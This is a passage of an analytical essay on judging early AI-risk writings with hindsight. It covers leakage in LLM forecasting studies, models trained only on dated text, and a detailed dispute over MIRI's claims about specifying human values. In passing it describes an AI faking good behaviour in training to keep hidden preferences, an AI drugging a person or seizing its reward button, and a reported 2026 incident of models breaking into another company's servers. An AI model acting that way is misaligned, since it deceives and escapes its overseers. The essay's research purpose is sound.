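Muehlhauser also had no rival texts graded, such as Hanson's posts from the 2008 debate. Getting the problem mostly right is impressive only if other people writing in the same years did worse. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had avoided this omission in an earlier exercise, described in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025), in which he used ChatGPT 5.1 to grade old comments on a technology forum for prescience. He took 30 front-page discussions from each day of December 2015, so forgotten commenters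 were graded alongside prescient ones. His grader still had as much hindsight as Muehlhauser's. The 930 model calls cost about $60, according to Karpathy's *HN Time Capsule* (2025).

Finally, only Claude checked Claude's reading. Running the same model again would not have helped much. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model used only sports fans' written comments to predict how they had rated a game day from 0 to 10. Over three runs, 87% of its predictions were identical and 99.9% were within a point of each other. A model this consistent will probably repeat its misreadings, so a second reader should be a person or another company's model. Another company's model would have been especially useful for the 2013 conversation, because Amodei now runs Anthropic, which makes Claude.

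### Telling a model to forget

An obvious fix is to tell the model to read as if it were still 2008. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction on nine models, telling them to use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023. The models answered 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 had resolved before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. The other 276 resolved after all the models' training data ended. If the models could follow the instruction, they should have done about equally well on both groups.

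Without the instruction, the average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, which is barely better than answering 50% to every question. The instruction closed 48% of this gap. (One table in the paper labels the 0.11 and 0.24 as results with the instruction, but that seems to be a mistake, because the gaps it reports for that condition are much smaller.) Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, since people's early forecasts on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones.

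Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem, because a model can use a later fact without mentioning it. When the researchers had the models write out their reasoning under the date instruction, over 98% of it contained no reference to later events. The reasoning of models specially trained to reason had the fewest such references, but these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067).

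In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It wrote that ceasefires within a year are rare, suggested 10–20% as a starting point, and answered 4%. A sensible person could have said the same in January 2023, so nobody can tell from this answer whether the model used its knowledge of what happened later. Li and colleagues could detect leakage only by averaging over many questions with known answers, and there is no known answer for what Omohundro meant by "resources".

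The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events are harder for models to suppress. If so, the incident of July 2026 would be hard to suppress too.

These results are about forecasting, so applying them to interpretation is an extrapolation. To test it, someone could ask two versions of a model how confident Omohundro was that machines would break into other machines. One version's training data would end before July 2026 and the other's after. The versions would differ in other ways too, so the test should also include passages unrelated to the incident. If the versions' answers differ mainly on the passages that seem to fit the incident, hindsight is the likely cause.

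An easier check is to test whether a model's training data already included the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes prompting a model for an outcome while giving it no evidence except the date. One model assigned a probability of about 97% to Amazon's capital spending having risen in the third quarter of 2020, and it had risen. Before showing a model an old essay, a researcher could ask it what happened when OpenAI tested its models in July 2026. If the model can describe the break-out, its reading of the essay is not free of hindsight.

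### Leaks through search, questions and scores

Even a model whose training data ended in 2008 could learn the outcome from a search engine. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for material on 393 resolved forecasting questions, using its filter for pages from before a given date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

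Pages containing leaks made a model look far better at forecasting than it was. On 93 questions from 2025, its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and improved to 0.11 with pages that contained major leaks.

Some of these pages had changed since their publication date, such as a missile database from 2017 that received updates until 2023. Others showed an old article beside links to recent news. One page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also leak later information through what it leaves out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which showed the model that there had been none by 2024.

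*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one forecasting system, is more reassuring. It estimates that only about 1.65% of search results leaked and concludes that this made no material difference to the system's scores. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because El Lahib and colleagues counted questions with at least one bad page and fetched about 100 pages for each. If 1.65% of pages leak independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak in 100 pages is

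1 − 0.9835^100 ≈ 0.81.

The risk therefore depends on how much text a system reads, and someone looking for every reply to a 2008 essay will want it to read a lot.

Search engines can also leak later knowledge through the order of their results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Even if every page had the right date, the selection would still reflect later events. A search for reactions to Omohundro may favour the critics and passages that people found important after July 2026.

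The wording of a question can give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw.

Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because reporters mostly write about things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 model on questions from this dataset without giving it any news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

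The question "Did Omohundro expect an AI to break into another company's servers?" is of the same kind. A model that knows nothing about July 2026 could still guess from the question that such a break-in had happened. This is another reason to write the list of commitments from the text alone and ask about all of them, including the dull ones.

If a model reads the old essays and forecasts later events from them accurately, its score can't show how much of that accuracy comes from leakage. Zhang and Stadie proved this for any set of forecasts and outcomes in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (August 2026). The amount of leakage is the difference between the model's actual error and the error it would have made without leakage, which nobody can observe. If the actual Brier score is 0.11, the score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.11 to 1, so leakage could have lowered the score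 by anything from 0 to 0.89. Adding more questions doesn't narrow this range.

The usual check compares a model's scores before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie applied it to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, and four still failed. Models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, so they can do better on questions close to it even if the answers weren't in their training data.

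This weakens the 52% figure from Li and colleagues somewhat, because part of the gap may come from better background knowledge rather than remembered answers. The distinction matters less for old essays, since a reader in 2008 had neither that knowledge nor the answers.

Zhang and Stadie also show that a little leakage can greatly reduce a forecast's error. They assume that leakage moves the forecast some fraction w of the way towards the truth, in which case the squared error falls by a share w(2 − w). For example, suppose the forecast would be 50% without leakage and the event happens. Leakage that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 75%, cuts the squared error by three quarters, from 0.25 to 0.0625.

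Measuring leakage requires an outside reference. One option is to look for a sudden jump in error at the model's training cutoff. Another is to compare the model with one that can't have seen the answers, which for old essays means one whose training data ended around the time of publication.

### Models trained only on earlier text

Several groups have built such models. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. They first trained a model on text from before 2000, then updated it one year at a time. The same team later made chat versions, described in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025). The series in *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) both start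 in 2013.

Other models have much earlier cutoffs. Economic historians released Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, in December 2025 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released Talkie, which they trained on English text from before 1931, in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

| Series | Cutoffs | Parameters | AI essays from 2000 to 2021 it could serve |
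| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChronoGPT | Every year, 1999–2024 | 124 million at first, 1.5 billion later | All |
| DatedGPT | Every year, 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion | From 2013 or 2014 on |
| Kelly and colleagues' models | Every year, 2013–2024 | 4 billion | From 2013 or 2014 on |
| Ranke-4B | Several, 1913–1946 | 4 billion | None |
| Talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | None |

The right training cutoff depends on the question. For Omohundro's 2008 paper, the 2007 model is better for estimating how likely something seemed before he wrote. The 2008 model is better for finding out how people then used a word such as "resources", because its training data may include replies to him. Of the three yearly series, only ChronoGPT goes back far enough for this paper, Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter and his 2008 debate with Hanson. All three could serve for MIRI's 2014 agenda and the 2021 exchange with Christiano.

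None of these models can do the job yet. ChronoGPT can take in 1,792 tokens at a time and Kelly and colleagues' models 2,048, or roughly 1,300 to 1,500 words, so neither could process Yudkowsky's whole chapter at once. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, Yan and colleagues report scores of 23% to 25% for all three series, no better than guessing. DatedGPT's 2024 model followed instructions such as length limits only 35% of the time. Kelly and colleagues argue that avoiding later text reduces performance very little. Their best model comes close to ordinary models of its size on some tests of common sense, but it averaged 58% over seven tests, compared with 69% for Google's Gemma-3-4B.

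Talkie is larger but not much more useful as a reader. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions as particular writers from 1831 to 1930 might have. When a question called for a short passage, Talkie scored 33 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 72, on a scale where real passages from the period average 90. As recently as 2025, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* found no evidence that simply prompting a modern model to write as someone from the past gave convincing results. Modern models have clearly improved at this, but the benchmark measures whether an answer fits the period, and a model can write like someone from 1913 even though its training data covers the war that began in 1914.

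A cutoff doesn't give a model a fixed point of view, either. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian describes asking 100 instances of Talkie what year it was and getting a median answer of around 1860. A model with a 2008 cutoff might similarly reflect the web of the late 1990s as much as the views of people who read Omohundro's paper.

### How later choices get into dated models

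Some later information gets into these models by mistake. Talkie's makers filtered its training data for anachronisms, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. They say later facts can get in through misdated modern documents or later introductions and footnotes in old books. Older software for turning scanned pages into text garbles the words so badly that training on its output is only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, while modern AI transcribers tend to insert modern facts. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

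He and colleagues tested their models for errors of this kind by having a sister series, ChronoBERT, name the winners of American presidential elections. No version named a president first elected after its cutoff. This is good evidence against gross leakage, but the test could miss subtler leakage because an election winner is a single well-known fact.

Selection is harder to detect because every document in a biased collection can be genuine. People decided which books to scan and which websites to keep, often long after publication. If libraries had preferred books that later seemed important, a 1913 model would overestimate how many people had expected the war. He et al. also kept only text that a classifier from 2024 rated as educational, so a later judgement about quality affected even what the 1999 model learned. For AI essays, the most likely distortion is that Yudkowsky's posts survive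 in several copies while some of his critics' blogs have disappeared. A model trained on what remains would make his views seem more prominent in 2008 than they were.

Developers can also introduce modern influences when they teach a model to converse. Levine and colleagues started with etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but then used Claude to judge Talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier version answered in listicles. Yan and colleagues had a modern model write the questions and answers for each year's training, but let it use only words from a document of that year, plus connecting words such as "and" and "which". A program discarded anything that broke this rule. A modern model still chose the documents and what to ask about them.

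### What models can do now

Language models that have information about the outcome can still do work that people can check without relying on the model's judgement. The best example is listing every sentence in an essay that might be a claim about the world, since a simple program can confirm that each listed sentence is in the text.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) tested something similar on shorter texts in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. They had models split the explanations for their forecasts into single claims, then looked up when each claim first became public and estimated how much it had moved the forecast. Claims from after the cutoff date carried 1% to 5% of the weight when three models had only an instruction about the date, and 5% to 13% when they had date-filtered search. When a second stage removed these claims and searched again, their share fell to 1% to 2%, and the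 forecasts lost little accuracy. But this method measures only the influence of claims that the explanations mention. The model that combines the remaining claims still contains information about what happened, which could contaminate its forecast.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can find all the claims in a long theoretical essay. One way would be to have two models from different companies list the claims, then count how many appear on both lists. If one model finds 40 claims, the other finds 35, and 28 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50. The two lists together contain 47 claims, so about three are missing. This estimate assumes that the models miss claims independently. They probably miss some of the same ones, which would make the true total higher.

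Models could also look for replies written at the time, though this too is only a proposal for essays on AI. An open web search is a poor way to find them because of the problems El Lahib and colleagues found. They recommend searching frozen copies of the web with reliable dates, but did not test whether this solves the problems. For the 2008 posts, a model could search archived comments, and a person could check the date and wording of whatever it found.

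Researchers could also use language models to argue for rival readings of a text. Underwood and colleagues gave models a choice between a real historical passage and a weak answer that the same model had written earlier. Models that reason before answering chose the real passage 71% to 84% of the time. They seem better at criticising an imitation of the past than at producing one. A researcher could therefore have one model argue that the village-idiot picture was about speed and another that it was only about range, with each quoting only documents from before a set date. A person can judge the quotations, so the models' exposure to the outcome in training matters less. Nobody has yet shown that this leads people to better interpretations.

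The last use is to put claims into neutral wording for raters who haven't seen the essay. Yan and colleagues' rule could help, because a model limited to Omohundro's own words and connecting words can't add "sandbox" or "server". But a rater who reads his own words about a chess robot resisting shutdown may recognise the author. Avoiding this would mean changing the chess robot to "a system with a harmless goal", which breaks the rule, so a person should approve each such change before anyone looks at outcomes. The organisers could then ask a few people who know the field to guess the author of each claim. If they often guess right, the wording isn't neutral enough.

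## A worked dispute: did early essays say human values would be hard to specify?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people found that it usually did what they meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Some took this as evidence against Yudkowsky's 2007 essay about a machine that grants wishes. He replied that they had misread it, and the argument was still going in 2025. This dispute is a good case for trying the whole procedure because the essay is short, and MIRI and its critics left dated documents on the same question from 2013 to 2018.

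### The mother in the burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that their elderly mother is stuck in a burning building and that they use a wheelchair, so they can't go in after her. They have an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. The device isn't conscious and doesn't accept instructions in English, so the user has to describe the outcome in physical terms, by picking out the mother's body from a photograph and telling the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building.

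The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air. Forbidding explosions doesn't help, because she then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user wanted her to live but asked for distance. Even asking for her to live would leave out her health, her state of mind, and what the user would give up to save her, such as the family dog or a convicted murderer's life. Each correction adds another judgement, until the wish lists the user's opinion of every possible future.

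Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He accepted that a finite message could describe that morality, since a finite brain produces all of a person's moral judgements, but he thought the message would be long. He called anything that grants wishes a genie, and argued that a genie is safe only if it shares the values that led the person to make the wish.

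Most of the essay is a thought experiment, which commits him to nothing on its own, but the conclusion commits him to two claims. The first is that any short description of a goal will leave out something that matters. A simple physical goal that a very powerful system could pursue without disaster would count against this claim. The second is that a powerful genie without human values is unsafe, whatever anyone asks of it. The essay gives no dates and makes no claim about what an AI could learn from people.

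### Understanding, specification and motivation

People have taken the essay, and MIRI's later work on the same subject, to make one or more of these claims:

- **Understanding:** an AI would not understand what people value.
- **Specification:** it would be hard to write down human values, or extract them from data, in a form that a machine could use as a goal.
- **Motivation:** it would be hard to make an AI care about human values, even if it understood them perfectly.

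GPT-4's ability to answer moral questions well is strong evidence against the claim about understanding and some evidence against the claim about specification. It is only weak evidence about motivation, because a system can know what people want and still pursue something else. So two people can agree about what GPT-4 does but disagree about whether it refutes the essay.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

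In October 2023, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, made the most careful case against MIRI. He said that MIRI had never thought AIs would fail to understand human values. His criticism concerned specifying those values, which he defined as producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.

Barnett distinguished such a function from mere understanding because an AI that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. With an explicit function, developers can get an answer about any outcome and use the answers to train another system. He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to providing one, because it followed the intention behind an instruction instead of the literal words, and its written judgments of which outcomes were good or bad were nearly as reliable as an average human's. In the comments, he gave a better than 50%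 chance that developers could build a safe human-level AI roughly this way, by training one model on another's judgments of outcomes.

He claimed that MIRI had described two difficulties, specifying human values and making an AI pursue them, and that the first now looked smaller than MIRI had said. He therefore thought MIRI's researchers should be somewhat more optimistic. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about anyone, or that the rest of the problem was easy.

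Barnett expected the objection that judging as well as a human is not good enough. He answered that the 2007 essay sets no higher standard, since it refers to the judgements "you would make", which an ordinary brain contains. This is a fair reading of the essay. Some defenders of MIRI replied that Yudkowsky had asked for more elsewhere, when he proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Barnett took that proposal as an ideal to hope for, not the minimum for avoiding extinction.

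Citations of his own post also need a date and a version, because he later added a paragraph to clarify the difference between understanding and specification. The version that MIRI's researchers answered already contained a shorter statement of that difference. About a year after publishing, he wrote that he had been careless with his language and that readers had misunderstood him in a predictable direction. It would be unfair to his critics to quote the current text as evidence that they ignored a plain statement.

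### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said critics had missed a step in his argument. He argued that getting anything into an AI's preferences is already difficult and unreliable, and that the complexity of human values makes this worse. Getting information about those values into an AI's predictions is much easier, and he thought GPT-4 had shown progress only on that.

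He compared GPT-4's skill at predicting people to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings would be useful if anyone could build the machine, but having them is no reason to expect that anyone can. He admitted that he had not expected GPT-4, and said this was why MIRI had not guarded against the misunderstanding in its older explanations.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained why preferences should be harder to instil than beliefs. He said that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will make predictions that fail, and correcting the fault will probably improve its reasoning about other subjects too. But an AI with the wrong preferences can predict just as well as one with the right ones. Suppose its makers want it to produce diamonds, but it wants to calculate digits of pi. If it works out that pleasing its makers will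 eventually get it more digits, it will behave as they hope, and training will not correct its preferences.

One commenter objected that developers choose what training corrects. If half of an AI's training examples test whether it behaves well, it will get as much correction for bad conduct as for false beliefs, and the corrections will become finer as it learns. This is a good answer for AIs that cannot yet hide their aims. Bensinger's example concerns an AI that can. For such an AI, the number of training examples matters less than whether developers can tell real good behaviour from faked good behaviour.

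Bensinger also disputed Barnett's history. He agreed that the Outcome Pump cannot understand English but said the argument does not depend on this, because somebody would still have to get the right content into the pump's goals even if it spoke perfect English. He added that if MIRI had thought poor language ability was a large part of the problem, it should be easy to find someone there saying so in the past twenty years. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it could match people in science generally. He called this an update to some of their models of AI.

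When Barnett explained again that he meant an explicit function people could consult, Bensinger said he now saw how this differed from an AI being good with language, but he still did not think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. Nate Soares likewise estimated that choosing what to aim an AI at was less than 20% of the difficulty.

Another objection to Barnett was that a very short program could phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this would solve much. Other commenters pointed out that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could judge an enormous number of outcomes during training. This does make the model a far more useful judge, but it does not show that an AI trained on the model's judgments would come to care about what those judgments measure.

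### How much the complexity matters

Yudkowsky's extra step is easier to assess with numbers. One commenter restated it this way: nobody knows how to steer an AI towards particular values, so it will end up with whatever values training happens to produce. Training probably favours simple values, and human values are not simple, so the AI is unlikely to have them.

Another commenter replied that complexity hardly matters in this version. If it takes N bits to describe a set of values and every bit has to come out right by luck, the chance of success is 1 in 2^N. With N = 100, that is about 1 in 10^30. Even values far simpler than ours would be practically impossible to hit, so the whole difficulty would come from the inability to steer toward chosen values.

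The complexity of human values matters if developers can partly steer an AI's preferences. If they can fix 90 bits and must leave the rest to chance, they will match values that take 100 bits to specify about once in 1,024 (2^10) attempts, but values that take 1,000 bits only once in 2^910. The argument therefore needs a premise about how well developers can steer those preferences, and the 2007 essay does not contain one. GPT-4's answers to moral questions don't establish how well developers can do this either.

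GPT-4 also does not show that human values are simple. A commenter noted that Yudkowsky had traced human values to evolution, which implies that they take much less information than the human genome contains. The commenter estimated that GPT-4 is about 1,000 times the size of the genome. A model that large could represent very complex values. If Yudkowsky was too pessimistic, it was about how hard human values would be to obtain.

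### What MIRI and its readers wrote before GPT-4

Everyone quoted so far on GPT-4 was writing after its release, so earlier documents should count for more. The oldest relevant record is a remark that critics have used against Yudkowsky, that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Another commenter wrote it and went on to say that "EY makes a similar point". Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and that he would try to remember the line. The comment probably dates from around 2010, because it refers to what people might have said about computer chess sixty years earlier.

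One of Barnett's allies in the 2023 discussion claimed that Yudkowsky had clearly thought AIs would not grasp human concepts until about the time they became superintelligent, and that this was a major part of the problem. Barnett cited the exchange about the English sentence as some support for this. The exchange does suggest that Yudkowsky expected little time between AI that understands English and AI that can control the world. But the comment Yudkowsky praised was about the pace of progress, not about what makes an AI safe, and it set only a loose limit. The commenter doubted that going from English to controlling the Earth would take as long as chess programs had taken to go from legal moves to beating grandmasters, which was a few decades. That much time has not yet passed since AI began to understand English.

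The most important early record is a September 2013 essay by Bensinger, which argued that a superintelligence would know what people want but not care. He was answering Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, who thought that a machine confused enough to "maximize human pleasure" by putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger replied that a superintelligence would understand the instruction better than the person who gave it, but by then its goals would depend on choices its programmers had made when they understood much less. The essay plainly rejects the idea that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, and it appeared ten years before Barnett's post.

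The essay also supports Barnett. Bensinger wrote that programmers would have to give an early version of the AI the right criteria before it was clever enough to work them out, and that if one of those criteria was slightly off, "we lose the world". He thought this early version might not understand an instruction to start working out what people really mean. He therefore treated specification as a serious difficulty, partly because language ability might arrive too late to help.

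Barnett pointed out that the slogan about the genie is easy to misread. Bensinger's genie cares about the goal its programmers wrote and pursues it exactly, but it doesn't care what they meant. So the slogan describes a badly specified goal at least as much as a failure to instil a good one, and anyone who cites it to show that MIRI was talking only about motivation leaves out half of the essay.

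Loosemore continued the argument in a paper that members of the forum LessWrong debated in 2014 and 2015. A defender of Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would know its programmers did not want the dopamine drip, and would understand people's protests without changing course. Another participant, who thought that intelligence must give some protection against stupid mistakes, said that MIRI had already conceded this and now located the problem in motivation. Loosemore quoted the line about the genie as MIRI's answer and called it incoherent. Since MIRI's supporters and opponents described its position in the same way, they probably understood it.

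One contributor to that debate suggested that there is a risk if one piece of software understands human values and another carries out plans, but asked what the risk would be if the same software did both. Language models are closer to the second case than the systems people had in mind in 2007 or 2013. But using one network for both tasks does not guarantee that its information about human values will always govern its actions.

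In 2016 Soares published a paper on value learning, which means having an AI learn from data what people value. His abstract warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended", which is the claim about motivation. But he also wrote that human preferences are complex and often contradictory, and that safely extracting them from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He expected the extraction to be hard even when the machine already has a model of a person. This passage is the clearest statement of the view that Barnett attributed to MIRI.

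In a talk the same year on why aligning AI is hard, Yudkowsky told a story about programmers who give an AI a badly chosen utility function, with disastrous results. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares then said the critical work was designing a good process for learning values and making sure that the part of the AI that chooses actions is correctly connected to the result.

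Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's write-ups of the cauldron example, later explained that it was meant to expose a gap in the theory of rational agents. Nobody could write down a simple formal goal that would make an ideal agent fill a cauldron and then stop, even though the task sounds easy. He said it had not occurred to him that people would take the example as a forecast about trained networks. This is believable, given how abstract MIRI's research was at the time, but someone who heard Soares call the story realistic could reasonably have expected real AIs to make this kind of mistake.

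The 2017 version of the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein contains the best evidence for both sides. They wrote that a system's makers must build it to pursue the intended goals, because being smart enough to figure out those goals does not make it pursue them. As an analogy, they noted that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable still use contraceptives. They also wrote that stating the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks".

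However, they did not conclude that specification was hopeless. They observed that nobody can write a rule that identifies cats in photographs, but people can build a system that learns to do it from examples, and an AI could similarly learn values from training data. GPT-4 fits that suggestion fairly well. A critic who quotes only the words "implausible if not impossible" from the agenda makes GPT-4 look like evidence against a passage that partly anticipated it.

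An Arbital page from about the same time described an ideal function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value, and said this "probably solves the whole problem". Barnett took the page as evidence that Yudkowsky considered specification central. The previous sentence on the page concerns identifying value, so "the whole problem" more naturally means that problem than all of alignment. The function would also have to judge value far better than GPT-4 or any human.

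In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described what he called the misspecified goal argument, that a superintelligent AI with a slightly wrong goal would cause a catastrophe. He said that if he met someone new from MIRI, he would be unsure whether this was their main reason for worrying about AI, but that he would assume it was for people outside MIRI who shared its outlook. Shah knew the field well, and he was writing before there were language models like GPT-4 to explain away. His answers suggest that MIRI had not made clear how important it thought the difficulty of specifying goals was, and that many sympathetic readers had taken it to be the main problem. Bensinger accepted in 2023 that MIRI should have said more about the difficulty of instilling goals.

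### Testing the preface of 2024

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to the 2007 essay. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He said the example is "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all" and that the essay's point is how much information human values contain. The preface is a recollection, so readers should check it against the essay itself.

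The essay supports Yudkowsky on the main point. The Outcome Pump has no mind and no language, so its failure to save the mother cannot show that an intelligent machine would misunderstand the request. In the original text, he also discussed how long a message would have to be to describe all of a person's judgements, which is the point the preface says he was making.

His remark about AI is true only in a narrow sense. The Outcome Pump is not an AI, but he called it a genie of the kind for which no wish is safe, and he classified genies by their power and intelligence. He added that a more intelligent genie would find plans that neither he nor the reader would think of. On 25 November 2007, he linked to the essay in another post, where he complained about people who make wishes to "the genie of an imagined AI". Readers who took the genie to stand for an AI were following his own usage. The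 preface is right about what the essay does not claim, but it understates the essay's connection with AI.

In the comments under the essay, Barnett and Yudkowsky then argued about whether it described a problem of outer alignment (choosing the right objective for an AI) rather than inner alignment (getting the AI to adopt that objective). Yudkowsky objected that someone else had invented this distinction years later and that he did not think in those terms. Skinner would have sympathised with this objection, but Barnett said he was using the term only as a label. The essay does describe the problem he meant, because its user chooses an objective that leaves out nearly everything that matters.

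Yudkowsky had a better argument about what happens when developers connect an AI to a function that judges outcomes. The function has to exist physically somewhere, for example as a person who presses a button. A capable AI may find that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, gets the same reward. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, because evaluating a plan is usually easier than producing one. Neither was relying on the 2007 essay by this stage, so this part of the dispute doesn't bear on whether the essay was right.

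### The claims and their outcomes

The table separates commitments that people often score together. No record attaches a probability to any of them.

| Commitment | Reading | Records from the time | Condition | Outcome as of late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A superintelligence would not understand what people value | Understanding | Against: Bensinger in 2013, both sides of the Loosemore debate, Soares in 2016 | Someone builds a superintelligence | Never claimed |
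| AI would understand language well only shortly before it became superintelligent | Understanding, for earlier AIs | For: the exchange about the English sentence; weaker support from Bensinger in 2013 | None | Too pessimistic about when language ability would arrive |
| Nobody could write out human values by hand, even for simple tasks | Specification | For: Yudkowsky in 2007, the 2017 agenda | Someone tries to write them as explicit rules | Still stands |
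| It would be hard to get a function from data that judges about as well as a person | Specification | For: Soares in 2016 and 2017. Against: the agenda's comparison with cats | None | Too pessimistic |
| It would be hard to get a function that a superintelligence could safely maximise | Specification | For: Yudkowsky in 2007, the Arbital page | An AI pursues the function far harder than today's AIs can | Untested |
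| It would be hard to make a very powerful AI care about human values | Motivation | For: Yudkowsky in 2007, Bensinger in 2013, Soares in 2016, the 2017 agenda | An AI is powerful enough to get its way against people | Untested |

MIRI never claimed that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, so critics who count this as a failed forecast are wrong. Barnett does not make this mistake. The expectation that good language ability would come late was wrong, as Bensinger has admitted, but he denied that MIRI's case for danger depended on it.

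Barnett is right that MIRI described specifying human values as a separate difficulty. He is also right that getting humanlike judgements from a machine has turned out easier than Soares suggested in 2016. Developers got them mostly by training models on human text and feedback, without a theory of human values. MIRI was wrong about this, though its error was smaller than the one people usually attribute to it.

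A function can judge ordinary outcomes well and still be unsafe as the target of a very powerful system, because the system would search for the outcomes that score highest, including strange ones that the function misjudges. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that developers have so far faced the easy version of outer alignment, and that when models showed misaligned personas, people could easily verify that something was wrong. Nobody knows whether a language model's judgements would stay accurate when people can no longer check the results.

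Soares made one forecast that could test part of this sooner. He did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on data through 1990, to come up with indirect proposals for what a superintelligence should do, like those Yudkowsky, Christiano and others had made. He called this only a tangential test of the ability he cared about. Models trained on older text, such as Talkie, are still too weak for a fair test.

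### Where a fair reader could disagree

The verdict on learning values from data is the most open to dispute, because Soares's 2016 sentence includes the word "safely". If he meant that it would be hard to extract preferences well enough for a superintelligence to act on them, GPT-4 doesn't count against him, and the entry belongs with the untested claims. But his examples suggest he had everyday tasks in mind. The broom in his 2017 talk fails at one because its goal leaves out things that any person would have mentioned, and current models seldom need anyone to mention them.

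Bensinger would probably object to treating specification as a major commitment. He said in 2023 that MIRI had consistently seen the main problem as aiming a superintelligence at any goal at all, and choosing the right goal as a smaller but still significant step. Soares divided the critical work into two parts but did not say that one was much smaller, so his division fits Bensinger's account only loosely. A reader who trusts that account could keep the verdict but give it little weight when judging MIRI overall.

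The entry on language ability rests on weak evidence, namely Yudkowsky's praise for someone else's comment, a passage about early AI in Bensinger's essay, and an admission made after GPT-4. Someone who accepts only clear statements from the time could reasonably remove the entry from the table.

Critics of MIRI could dispute the last entry by arguing that motivation has now been tested. Several commenters in 2023 asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not act on them, given that it usually does what people want. One defender of MIRI's view answered that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the hard part was always making powerful AIs care robustly. He said he would change his mind if developers could make models that nobody could talk out of their guardrails, without relying on separate filters. This condition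 is useful because it could be met, and so count against the claim, before anyone builds a superintelligence.

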